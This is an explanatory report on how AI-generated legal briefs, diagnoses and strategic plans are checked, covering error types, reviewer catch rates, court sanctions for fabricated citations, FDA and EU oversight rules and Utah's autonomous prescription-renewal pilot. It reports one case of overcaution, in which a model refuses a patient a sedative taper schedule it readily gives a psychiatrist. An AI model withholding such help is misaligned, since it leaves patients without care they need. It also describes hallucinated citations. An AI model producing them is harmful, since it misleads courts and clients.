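# Who checks AI-generated legal arguments, medical diagnoses and strategic recommendations when people cannot easily do so

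## What checking AI advice involves in law, medicine and strategy

Lawyers, doctors, executives and military staffs increasingly take advice from artificial intelligence (AI), particularly large language models (LLMs), which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text and write text in reply. *Validation* means establishing that a piece of advice, or the system that produces it, is good enough to act on. The *reviewer* is the person who examines an output before anyone uses it and may accept, change or reject it. Professionals have long reviewed the work of their juniors, as when partners read junior lawyers' drafts and senior doctors go over trainees' cases. AI output is harder to review because it can arrive faster than people can read it, and because in some tasks the system is more accurate than the reviewer.

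### Three outputs and four ways to check them

An appellate brief asks a higher court to uphold or overturn a lower court's decision. It makes claims about the law, most of which rest on a cited case or statute. A reviewer can look up each case to confirm that it exists, then read it to see whether the court held what the brief claims, which takes longer. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) quotes a public defender who gave the example of asking a commercial research tool whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defense. The tool may describe a split among the state's courts and cite a case that does not support its answer, which a reviewer would discover only by reading the case.

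A differential diagnosis is a list of the diseases that could explain a patient's condition, usually ranked, with reasons for and against each. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) describes Dr. CaBot, a system that writes one from a case description. It retrieves two similar cases from a collection of more than 6,000, runs up to 25 searches over about 1.6 million abstracts of clinical papers, and writes a discussion with citations. A doctor can check the diagnosis by reading the cited papers, working through the case unaided, asking a specialist, or ordering a test and seeing what happens to the patient. When five internists read Dr. CaBot's discussions alongside those of human experts, they identified the source correctly in only 16 of 62 trials.

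Strategic advice concerns commitments of resources and courses of action that shape long-term performance, such as entering a new market (Allen and McDonald, 2026, *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*). Military staff face a similar task, with less time, when they plan how to strike a set of targets with the aircraft and weapons they have. In a US Air Force exercise reported by Breaking Defense (2025), AI tools produced ten such plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about sixteen minutes, but not all of the AI plans would have worked. A reviewer can look up the facts behind a plan (the size of the market, the range of the aircraft), rework the reasoning, or ask another adviser. However, the reviewer cannot know whether the plan was wise until someone has carried it out, and may not know even then.

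Looking up a source takes little effort but exposes only the errors that a record contradicts. Redoing the reasoning exposes far more, but it uses up the time the AI was supposed to save. A second opinion, from a colleague or another AI system, saves the reviewer that work, but if the two opinions differ, somebody still has to choose between them, and if they agree, both may share a mistake. The outcome is usually the most convincing check, but it comes too late for the decision at hand. A series of outcomes can still show whether the system deserves trust next time.

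### Errors of commission and omission

The check a reviewer needs depends on the kind of error. In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, Williams (2026) distinguishes two kinds. An *error of commission* is a mistake visible in the output, such as an invented case or a misread scan. An *error of omission* is something missing from the output that should be there, such as a controlling precedent or a diagnosis never considered. Nothing in the output points to what is missing, so Williams concludes that a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work.

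A legal brief can cite four real cases that all support its argument and still omit a ruling from last spring in which the state's highest court decided the other way. The brief would read the same if that ruling did not exist, so a reviewer who works from the text alone cannot tell whether contrary authority is missing. Catching the omission requires knowledge from outside the brief. A specialist who remembers the ruling would notice the gap in seconds, but that knowledge comes from earlier work, which the specialist would not have done in an unfamiliar area of law.

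A missing authority is harder still to notice when the system supplies a plausible wrong one instead. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested this on passages from American court opinions. Each passage cited a case, and the model had to pick the holding (the legal point decided) for which the court cited it. In 1,670 of 5,314 passages, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case and offered "none of these" as an option. Six LLMs still picked a wrong holding in 38 to 86 percent of those passages. They were mostly small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

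*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) counts both kinds of error in medical advice from AI. Its 100 cases are based on real requests from primary care doctors for a specialist's written advice. The researchers used eight LLMs to list actions a doctor might take in each case, merged the duplicates, and had three physicians rate each of the remaining 4,249 actions on a nine-point scale. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher counts as a harm of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower counts as a harm of commission. For a simple urinary tract infection, for example, an answer might omit the urine test or recommend opioids for the pain. Across 20 LLMs and four clinical AI tools, omissions made up more than 80 percent of the severe errors.

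That share may be somewhat inflated, since the automatic grader often counted advice as missing when an answer implied it without stating it, and many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up. Omissions are still dangerous because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a trusted answer that is incomplete looks just like a complete one. Counting them also took work from physicians, who had to decide what belonged in an answer before anyone could grade it.

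A poorly designed grading scheme can miss most harmful omissions. In one scenario from *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), a patient has ten days of the sedative alprazolam left, cannot find a doctor to renew it, and asks for a schedule to taper off safely. Claude Opus refused to give one in all five graded answers and suggested other places to get help. When the same case came as a question from a psychiatrist, it supplied a schedule every time. Across the whole test, an AI grader following a detailed protocol written by a physician found harmful omissions in 551 responses. A faster, cheaper AI grader scored 477 of those as having none. Two physicians who applied the cheaper grader's rubric to a sample agreed with that grader about as well as they agreed with each other, so Gringras blames the rubric, which gives a low harm score to any refusal that refers the user to usable help. Gringras wrote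 the scenarios to set caution against medical need, so the proportion of missed omissions does not carry over to ordinary questions.

AI advice on strategy often fails to account for the particular firm. In a *Harvard Business Review* article on what it calls "trendslop", Natalia Levina warns executives that an LLM is not the colleague who looks into the specifics of the situation and pushes back when everyone gets comfortable.

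Errors of commission also differ in how much work they take to find. A *hallucinated citation* is an AI-produced reference to a source that does not exist or does not say what is claimed. A search exposes a non-existent case but not a real case that fails to support the claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) warns that review limited to whether cases exist would miss this second kind of error, which appears in 933 of the 2,203 court matters in a tracker that Demir cites. Errors are harder still to find when no single citation is at fault. No5, an English barristers' chambers, notes that an answer can cite only real authorities and still miss the controlling distinction or draw an inference that does not follow. David Howorth of the software company Avvoka, quoted by Joanna Goodman in the *Law Gazette*, describes a similar problem in contracts, where a plausible clause looks correct but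 is wrong for the matter at hand.

### Measuring a reviewer

Two rates describe how well a reviewer performs. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer detects and corrects. The *wrongful override rate* is the share of correct AI outputs that the reviewer replaces with something wrong.

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right. A reviewer with a catch rate of 60 percent repairs 60 of the 100 wrong answers. With a wrongful override rate of 5 percent, the same reviewer spoils 45 of the 900 right ones, and the number of right answers rises from 900 to 915. Now let the system improve to 980 right answers while the reviewer's rates stay fixed. The reviewer repairs 12 answers and spoils 49, and the total falls from 980 to 943. In general, if *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *w* the wrongful override rate, review adds right answers only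 when

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*.

At the rates above, that holds as long as the system errs in more than about 7.7 percent of cases. The formula weights all errors equally, so a reviewer who lowers overall accuracy may still be worth having if the errors they catch are the ones that would kill patients.

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny, lowers the share of AI errors that people catch. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured it among pathology experts, who first estimated the percentage of tumor cells in a tissue sample alone and then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI support, the experts moved their estimate across a 25 percent threshold to the AI's side. Of these changes, 29 were from wrong to right and 38 were from right to wrong. The paper reports the 38 as an automation bias rate of about 7 percent. That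 is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so it doesn't show what share of the AI's errors the experts caught.

Researchers on automation bias also use the terms commission and omission, but for errors by the user. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) defines an error of commission as following incorrect advice and an error of omission as missing a problem that the machine did not flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both patterns in aviation and in monitoring tasks.

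All of these rates presuppose a *reference standard*, the answer that counts as correct when someone tests a system. In medicine it may be a tissue examination, a combination of tests or the verdict of a panel. *Test evaluation trials present different challenges for trial managers* cautions that panel members may disagree even when they have decision rules. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) observe in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* that most conditions have no single error-free test, which is why panels are common. Buckley and colleagues faced this problem when they tested Dr. CaBot on 72 patients whose illnesses earlier doctors had been unable to diagnose. Full evaluation eventually produced a diagnosis for 26. For the other 46, the reference standard was a diagnosis that experts had suggested after reading the records, so an AI answer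 that was right where the experts were wrong would have counted as an error.

### How the three fields differ

| | Law | Medicine | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record to check against | Published cases and statutes | Patient records, guidelines, research papers | Facts about the present, none about the future |
| Agreement among experts | High on whether a case exists, lower on the best argument | Often high, lower for rare disease | Often low, and weak evidence of being right |
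| Outcomes | Months in court, perhaps years for a contract | Days to years, sometimes never | Often years, with the alternative unseen |
| Who answers for the work | The lawyer or litigant who signs | A licensed clinician | An executive or commander, without a professional license |

Law has the best record, and validation is already routine in one part of it, technology-assisted review, where software sorts a fixed set of documents into those relevant to a lawsuit and the rest. People can label a sample by hand and count what the software missed, and Williams notes that courts have accepted the method on that basis for over a decade. A brief can't be checked this way because it has no fixed set of documents to sample. For strategy, the record can show at most that a plan is feasible, not that it is a good choice. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force account of a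 later exercise, Henley gives initial results in which 97 percent of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent for human planners, who took around 19 minutes.

The NOHARM physicians reached 95.5 percent concordance on which actions were appropriate or inappropriate, though concordance required only that three scores fall within a three-point band, so ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count as agreement. Lawyers have less basis for agreement because, as Williams observes, the correct answer to a legal task depends on the jurisdiction, on doctrine and on what the client is trying to achieve. In strategy, even strong agreement would be weak evidence that a recommendation is sound. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) cites an earlier finding that an LLM's ratings of startup pitches correlated at 0.52 with those of venture capitalists,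 and adds that the two may simply share the same biases.

Mistakes come to light soonest where someone has a reason to look for them. An opposing lawyer reads a brief to attack it, but nobody reads a signed contract that way until something goes wrong, according to Alex Smith of the software company iManage, whom Goodman cites. A court's ruling is also an imperfect measure of an argument's quality, because sound arguments sometimes lose and weak ones sometimes win. With strategic advice, the outcome comes later and is even harder to interpret. The client has to act before the results can show whether the recommendation was good, which is the problem *From Checker to Forecaster* (2026) addresses. A firm that enters a market also never sees what would have happened had it stayed out. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) concludes that judging the quality of decisions is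 hard, and sometimes impossible, without seeing how the alternative would have turned out.

Lawyers and doctors answer for their work and can lose the right to practice. Wu and colleagues note that AI developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it. Executives, by contrast, need no license to recommend a merger. Armed forces have a chain of command, but witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

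### Why checking fails

Sometimes checking takes too much time or effort. A staff officer who spent two minutes on each of the ten AI plans in the Air Force exercise would need twenty minutes, longer than the human team took to write three plans. People avoid extra effort even when the stakes are small. In a randomized experiment with 2,784 participants, summarized in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people were less likely to correct an AI's mistaken suggestions when doing so took more effort. According to Williams, a lawyer for whom a full check would take too much work can decline the task, work without the tool, use it only for the parts that are easy to verify, redo everything, or check what is checkable and accept the risk on the rest.

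In other cases the reviewer lacks the skill, and more time would not help much. People who represent themselves in New York courts can face the same duty as lawyers to review AI-assisted filings and certify the review, but Williams found no research on whether they can judge the quality of the AI's writing. Professionals have the same difficulty at the limits of their expertise. The primary care doctors behind the NOHARM cases wrote to specialists because they needed help with the answer, so they are poorly equipped to judge an AI's reply to the same question.

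Sometimes no accepted answer exists. Even with a year to work, a panel of the best strategists could not establish whether a company should enter a market. If they agreed on a verdict and a tester used it as the reference standard, the test would measure only agreement with the panel. Some questions in law and medicine have the same problem, such as a novel constitutional argument or the cases of the 46 patients whose diagnosis remained a suggestion.

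Cheaper tools and spot checks on a sample help when checking is too expensive, while training or a better-qualified reviewer helps when the person checking lacks the skill. None of these helps when there is no answer to check against, and the dispute is then about who has the authority to decide.

### Five views and four questions of fact

These difficulties have led to five views on who should validate AI advice. The first is that the professional who signs the work must check every output. The second is that a regulator should test the system before use and audit samples afterwards, which could allow *autonomous AI*, a system whose decisions take effect without a person approving each one first. The third is that AI systems and opposing parties should check one another. This view draws on *scalable oversight*, methods meant to let a weaker judge supervise a stronger system, and in particular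 on *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The fourth is that liability should fall on whoever controls the system, giving them a reason to pay for the right amount of checking. The fifth is that people must keep making the decisions, however accurate the machine becomes.

The choice among them depends largely on four factual questions. Do experts catch wrong AI advice when they see it? Does a human reviewer still improve the result when the AI is more accurate than the reviewer? Do AI checkers find the errors that people miss? Can anyone validate strategic advice?

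## The view that the professional who signs must check every output

Courts, bar associations and many doctors would leave the checking to the person who signs the work. They treat an AI system much like a junior colleague. It may do the research and write the draft, but a licensed professional has to read the result, correct it and take responsibility for it.

The professional often knows things that the system does not. A lawyer has met the client and may know that a key witness will not be convincing in court. A doctor has examined the patient and may have noticed something that nobody wrote down. If the prompt leaves out such a fact, the answer can fit the prompt and still be wrong for the patient. The doctor is the person most likely to see why.

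Professionals also face penalties that cannot be imposed on a language model. When a lawyer puts false material before an English court, the judges can criticize the lawyer in public, order them to pay the wasted costs, refer them to a regulator or start proceedings for contempt, which carries up to two years in prison.

That list comes from the High Court of Justice's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a judgment on two cases in which lawyers had relied on false citations. The judges also explained why a lawyer cannot delegate the duty. They compared research done with AI to a trainee solicitor's work or an internet search, which a lawyer may use while remaining responsible for what reaches the court. They endorsed another judge's remark that the administration of justice depends on courts being able to rely on lawyers. Courts could not do so if lawyers could answer complaints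 by blaming the tool.

### What lawyers have to verify

In American federal courts, lawyers' duty to check what they file is older than AI. According to the ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps*, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires lawyers to ensure that their filings are supported by evidence and rest on existing law or a nonfrivolous argument. A brief that cites an invented case breaks this rule whether a chatbot or a person invented it.

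In 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512, its first ethics opinion on generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers should never submit AI output "without an appropriate degree of independent verification or review" (quoted in LawNext's *In first ethics ruling on gen AI*, 2024). The appropriate degree depends on the tool and the task. Williams notes that the opinion lets lawyers check less when earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the results. The standard is therefore looser than a duty to check every output equally.

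The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) created Part 161 of the state's court rules, in force since June 1. Under Part 161, courts should not prohibit lawyers and litigants from using AI to prepare papers or require them to disclose its use, because a person who files a paper has the same duties either way. The order also contains a model rule that any court may adopt. Under the model rule, anyone who uses AI must carefully review the paper and independently ensure that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. Signing the paper certifies that this review took place, and the court may sanction a signer who did not do it properly. The New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts*, by a New York judge, describes the policy as an attempt to set a uniform minimum standard statewide and adds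 that questions remain about how courts will enforce existing ethical duties.

The English judges in *Ayinde* said that a lawyer must check AI research against authoritative sources before using it to advise a client or address a court. Those sources include the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' collection of judgments, the official law reports and the databases of reputable publishers. Managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers must take practical steps to make sure their colleagues comply, and judges in future hearings of this kind may ask whether they did. *Responsible Legal Augmentation* reads the judgment as rejecting both a ban on AI and uncritical acceptance of it.

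One error in *Ayinde* shows how little work such a check can take. The claimant's barrister wrote that the Housing Act 1996 requires a council to provide interim accommodation when a homeless person asks it to review a decision. The Act says that the council "may" provide it. Anyone who opened the statute could have seen the difference. (That the barrister had used AI was only an allegation, as Burges Salmon's *Professional conduct and AI* points out.)

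These rules deal much better with errors of commission than with errors of omission. Under New York's model rule, a lawyer's signature certifies only that the brief contains nothing fabricated, so a lawyer can sign truthfully even if an AI tool missed a controlling precedent that the lawyer never learned of. English solicitors must tell the court about relevant cases, but only those they know of. In both places, a regulator could still invoke general duties of competence.

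### Clinicians and the European rules

American law exempts some medical software from device regulation partly because a doctor can review its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act excludes decision software from the medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates if the software meets four conditions. It must not analyze medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines. It must support a health professional, since software that advises patients directly remains a device. It must also enable the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

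The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on January 29, explains how a developer can meet the last condition. It recommends that the label give the software's purpose, intended patients and required inputs, with a plain-language description of how the developers built and tested it. It also recommends that the output identify missing or unexpected data about the patient. A developer may instead make review possible in another way. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. The FDA adds that automation bias grows when people are in a hurry.

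A program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble can fall outside FDA oversight, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours cannot. The FDA also says it will not enforce the device rules against otherwise qualifying software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. One of its examples is a program that produces a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, and may name just one disease when the alternatives are highly improbable.

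McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes the January changes as a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without FDA review. The exclusion of urgent decisions limits this approach, and the National Law Review observes that many health care settings might count as time-critical.

The exemption depends on whether the software makes it possible for doctors to review the basis for its recommendations. Nobody has to show that doctors do review it, or that they find the errors when they do. Doctors can use the test results on the label to see how often the program is right across many patients, and so to help decide whether to use it at all, but they can't tell from those results whether its answer for a particular patient is wrong.

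The European Union's AI Act puts the first duty on the supplier. The Act's provision on human oversight, published online by the European Commission as *Article 14*, requires suppliers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 14 requires people to check each result only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

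The high-risk category covers only some of the advice that professionals use. It includes AI that helps judges research and apply the law, and the European Commission gives the example of a system that drafts decisions in small claims cases. That heading does not cover a law firm's brief-writing tool. Article 14 was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Union postponed it because technical standards were late and some member states had not set up their authorities. It will now apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as the courts, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. Systems on sale before those dates can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements unless their design changes significantly.

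*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the awareness requirement, arguing that the Act's focus on suppliers neglects how a system's design and the setting in which people use it cause over-reliance. A warning about automation bias does little to help a doctor who has to review forty results in a morning.

None of these rules covers most strategic advice. A chief executive who buys a competitor on an AI's recommendation signs no certificate of review.

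### How the duty has worked in court

The best-known failure is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case in which two lawyers used ChatGPT to find precedents. One of them had it draft a submission, which they filed word for word. ChatGPT had invented opinions, attributed them to real judges and given them docket numbers from unrelated cases. Looking up one of those numbers would have exposed the problem. The court sanctioned the lawyers. The Bar Standards Board, which regulates English barristers, described the case in a blog post that the High Court of Justice quotes in *Ayinde*.

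The case received wide publicity, but lawyers kept making the same mistake. Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations. It held 912 cases in November 2025, and Williams (2026) puts the total at more than 2,293.

The penalties vary widely. Charlotin's entries for November 2025 include many warnings, a fine of $500 in Connecticut, and a fine of $1,750 with a referral to the state bar in California. In Colorado, a lawyer's filing led to a $3,000 fine and, in a later order, $25,000 in costs. English judges have said that public criticism alone will rarely be enough. In the case heard alongside *Ayinde*, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, who had used publicly available AI tools. The judges decided that the solicitor's conduct did not meet the threshold for contempt, which requires more than negligence, and referred him to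 his regulator. They did the same with the supervising solicitor in *Ayinde* itself, but found that the paralegal working under him was not at fault, according to *UK High Court issues guidance on baseline expectations for practitioners using GenAI*.

*Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a federal case decided in Mississippi in June 2026, is a harder test of the view because the firm had done what regulators ask. It had a written policy requiring lawyers to verify AI output independently, but the policy did not ensure that they did so. One of its lawyers filed documents with hallucinations, and the court ordered the lawyer to attend training on AI tools. Williams argues that the policy failed to specify how much verification this tool and task needed. That may be too generous to the lawyer, since almost any check would reveal that a cited case does not exist.

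### What the database cannot show

A database of court decisions contains only the failures someone noticed. Charlotin includes a case when a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, and generally leaves out mere allegations. If the opponent and the judge both missed a fake citation, or the parties settled before anyone looked, it won't appear in a decision. Some entries may not involve AI. In one Missouri case, the court later accepted a technical audit suggesting that a person had made the errors.

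The total also doesn't account for how many filings use AI. Williams cites research on a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share flagged as containing AI-generated text rose from about 1 percent in 2023 to about 18 percent in 2026. If use grows that fast, detected failures can increase even as each lawyer becomes more careful. They can also increase because judges have learned what to look for. So the increase from 912 to more than 2,293 does not show that the duty to verify is failing, or that sanctions have no effect.

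Of the database's 50 latest entries in mid-November 2025, 41 involved at least one fabricated authority or exhibit. The others mostly concerned false quotations or misdescribed cases. None was listed as a failure to mention a controlling precedent. It would be surprising if AI tools invented cases so often but almost never missed a controlling one, so it is more likely that courts find the errors that are easy to find.

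The AI users in the same 50 entries were 24 lawyers, 24 people representing themselves, one expert witness and one judge. In almost half of the entries, then, no professional had signed anything. The arguments for trusting a signature do not apply to people who represent themselves, because they have no license to lose and may not know how to read a case.

### Whether opponents must check as well

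Some American courts now expect lawyers to check their opponents' citations too. In September 2025, in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for briefs with fabricated citations and quotations. The court also found the appeal frivolous, which would normally help the winning side recover its legal fees. But it refused to award them because the winning lawyers had not alerted it to the fabrications, and had apparently learned of them only when the court raised the issue. Two months later a trial court in Minneapolis called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not looked up his opponent's nonexistent cases. The judge said lawyers must do at least a basic check of the cases cited against them, but did not sanction the lawyer, who had cited nothing false himself.

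The ABA Journal article describes a case in which Joan Pablo Torres Campos sought shared custody of a dog he had owned with his former partner, Leslie Ann Munoz. Her lawyer refused in a letter that cited two fake cases. His lawyer replied without noticing, then cited the same cases in a proposed court order, which the trial judge adopted. Both lawyers and the judge could have looked the cases up. Torres appealed on the ground that the judge had relied on fictitious law. The appeals court agreed that this was an error, but held that he had forfeited the point because his own lawyer had submitted the order without verifying the citations.

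Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the ABA's ethics committee, objects to the trend of punishing lawyers whose own submissions are accurate, calling it a "slippery slope". He argues that the rules on false statements should not apply to people who did not sign the filing. He says lawyers used to look up an opponent's citation only if it seemed odd or was important to the argument, but accepts that judges no longer consider this enough. April Dawson, a law professor who tracks these rulings, replies that representing a client properly already includes reading the cases the other side relies on.

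Dawson's point is persuasive for any cited case that matters to the outcome, because a lawyer who has not read it cannot answer it. Wilkinson's point is stronger for the other citations. A lawyer who can produce a forty-citation brief in an afternoon imposes hours of checking on the opposing lawyer, whose client pays for them. A duty on opposing lawyers to check citations also doesn't help when the other party has no lawyer. In *Cojom v. Roblen*, the Connecticut case with the $500 fine, the judge noted that the lawyer's opponent was self-represented, so no adversary could point out the phony citations, and the court had to investigate them at its own expense.

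### Five options when checking is costly

The duties are easiest to follow when checking takes little effort. When it takes more, a lawyer is left with the five options that Williams lists. An employment lawyer would face these options if, for example, a client suddenly needed a brief on maritime law, which the lawyer has never practiced.

The lawyer can decline the work, which is sensible if the client can hire a specialist, but many people could not afford one. Williams cites a figure that low-income Americans get too little help, or none, with 92 percent of their civil legal problems. The lawyer can also take the work and not use the AI tool, which avoids the risk of AI error but gives up all of the tool's benefit. This option may become harder to defend. A task force of the New York State Bar Association raised the possibility in 2024 that lawyers might one day have a duty to use AI.

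A lawyer can split up the job and use the tool only for parts where its reliability is known and the result is easy to verify. For instance, the tool might put the dates in a set of shipping documents in order while the lawyer researches the law. Or the lawyer can use the tool for everything and verify everything, even if that means redoing the research. The remaining option is for the lawyer to verify what they can, accept the risk on the rest and sign.

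The lawyer may choose any of these five options but may not rely on the output without any review. Some of the five may still lead to liability if things go wrong. Of the options that use AI for the whole brief, only full verification matches the claim that the signer must check every output. Partial verification takes less work, and the judge cannot tell the two apart because the signature looks the same. According to Williams, certification indicates that a review took place, but the review's effectiveness depends on failure rates that nobody has measured. Medicine has far more evidence than law on whether reviewers who look carefully find the errors.

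### The cost objection

Critics of the signing rule argue that it can remove the reason for using AI. Williams takes up Yuvaraj's *verification-value paradox*, which holds that as AI makes drafting more efficient, the need to verify its output by hand grows, so the net value is often negligible.

Suppose a lawyer would need twelve hours to research and write a brief unaided, and an AI tool drafts one with thirty citations in a few minutes. Confirming that the cases exist takes two minutes each, or one hour in total. Reading them to see whether they support the argument takes another ten minutes each, or five hours. Searching for authorities the tool missed repeats much of the research and might take five more hours. A lawyer who does all three checks saves one hour. A lawyer who does only the first saves eleven, but has ruled out only invented cases. These figures are made up, but they illustrate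 how most of the time saved can come from skipping the slower checks.

Defenders of the rule can reply that lawyers had to spend these hours before language models existed, because citing thirty cases without reading them was already a breach of duty. They can add that the time needed for checking excuses few of the lawyers who have been caught. Most of the database entries described above involved fabricated material, and the first hour of checking would have exposed the invented cases.

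They also say where AI is worth using. The guidance for English judges, which the *Ayinde* judgment applies to lawyers as well, calls AI tools a poor way to find new information that the user cannot verify independently, but says they may be useful as a reminder of material the user would recognize as correct. A maritime specialist who reads an AI draft on maritime law knows most of the cases, so checking the draft is much less work than writing it. The employment lawyer needs the help most but doesn't know the cases, so checking the draft doesn't save that work.

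As a compromise, Opinion 512 recommends that lawyers check output in proportion to the tool and the task. This would be a good answer if lawyers knew how often each tool fails at each task. Williams reports that in one study, published in 2025, commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17 and 33 percent of queries. Newer tools may do much better, but the study cannot show how a current product will perform on a different kind of work. The state bar association has acknowledged that independent benchmarks are not available. Its committee on AI questioned whether lawyers can supervise a tool they do not understand, but still told them to vet tools for reliability.

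That leaves lawyers to run their own tests, which Opinion 512 allows for. These tests are usually too small to justify much trust in a tool. If a lawyer tries a tool on twenty documents and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 14 percent (at the 95 percent confidence level), and that assumes the lawyer would have spotted every mistake. The supplier may also change the model soon after the test, in which case the results may no longer apply.

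## The view that regulators should test the system and then audit samples

A regulator approves a blood pressure drug if it does more good than harm in trials, then continues to collect reports of side effects. Nobody checks beforehand whether the drug will work for each patient who takes it. A public body could handle AI advice the same way. It would test the system on many cases and, if the system did well enough, let it work without anyone approving each answer. Professionals would then audit a sample of the answers to see whether the system was still doing well.

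States license doctors on similar evidence. A doctor passes exams, treats patients under supervision for years, and can then prescribe without a countersignature. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, quoted in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), compares letting an AI system prescribe to giving it a medical license. He does not oppose this, but wants the system to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors.

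Testing the system and then auditing samples also takes less labor than reviewing every output. If doctors review the first 1,250 of 100,000 prescription renewals and a tenth of the rest, they read 11,125 cases, or about one in nine.

In a related argument, Williams says that legal institutions lack error rates for AI tools and for the lawyers who check them, and have relied instead on procedures such as policies, training and signed certificates. Only a test on cases with known answers could supply those rates.

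Medicine has a similar gap. In *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, Hughes (2026) reports that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, thinks the industry's biggest obstacle is a lack of proof that the tools work, rather than policy. A "sandbox" is a program in which a state relaxes some of its rules so that a company can try a new technology under supervision.

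### Utah's waiver for prescription renewals

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and allowed it to sign "regulatory mitigation agreements". Under such an agreement, the state stops enforcing particular rules against one company for a limited time, while all other rules still apply. The company submits a safety plan and reports its results every month.

The health technology company Doctronic signed an agreement with Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in October 2025, and its software began renewing prescriptions in January 2026. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* calls the program the first in the country to authorize autonomous AI renewals. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, the state's licensing division takes no action against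 the company for letting software authorize renewals, or against a Doctronic doctor merely for being the named prescriber. The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once, for up to 12 more, but the state can end it at any time. Federal law still applies, and patients can still sue.

A patient pays $4, proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against a national database. It then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy. If they don't, or if the case is complicated, it passes the patient to a doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer a renewal to one.

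The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a medicine, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. It still covers about 190 medicines, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). They include vitamin D and melatonin, but also the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. A comment in Drug Topics (2026) points out that the system cannot measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but a pharmacist can.

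Doctors' involvement declines over three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each renewal after the system has issued it.
3. From then on, doctors review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, along with a quarterly analysis of the cases that the system passed to a doctor.

The agreement counts patients across the whole program, but Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* and Nonalgorithmic both describe the first 250 patients as a separate count for each group of medicines. If the 250 applies to the whole list, that is little more than one patient per medicine, and doctors might never see a flecainide renewal before the system starts issuing them alone.

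### What Doctronic's results show

Doctronic's proposal cites *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, a study of 500 remote urgent-care visits that the company's chief executive and medical co-founder co-wrote. The AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2 percent of cases, but its top diagnosis matched in only 81 percent. The figures can differ because different diagnoses often lead to the same treatment, as when two viral infections both call for rest and fluids. Neither figure is strong evidence of how well the system handles renewals, where it has to decide whether someone should stay on a medicine that a doctor chose earlier.

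The pilot itself has produced more relevant evidence, but not much. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* includes an update from about three months after the launch. The program was still in phase one, and neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where the AI and the doctors disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk to the patient as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users much less likely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

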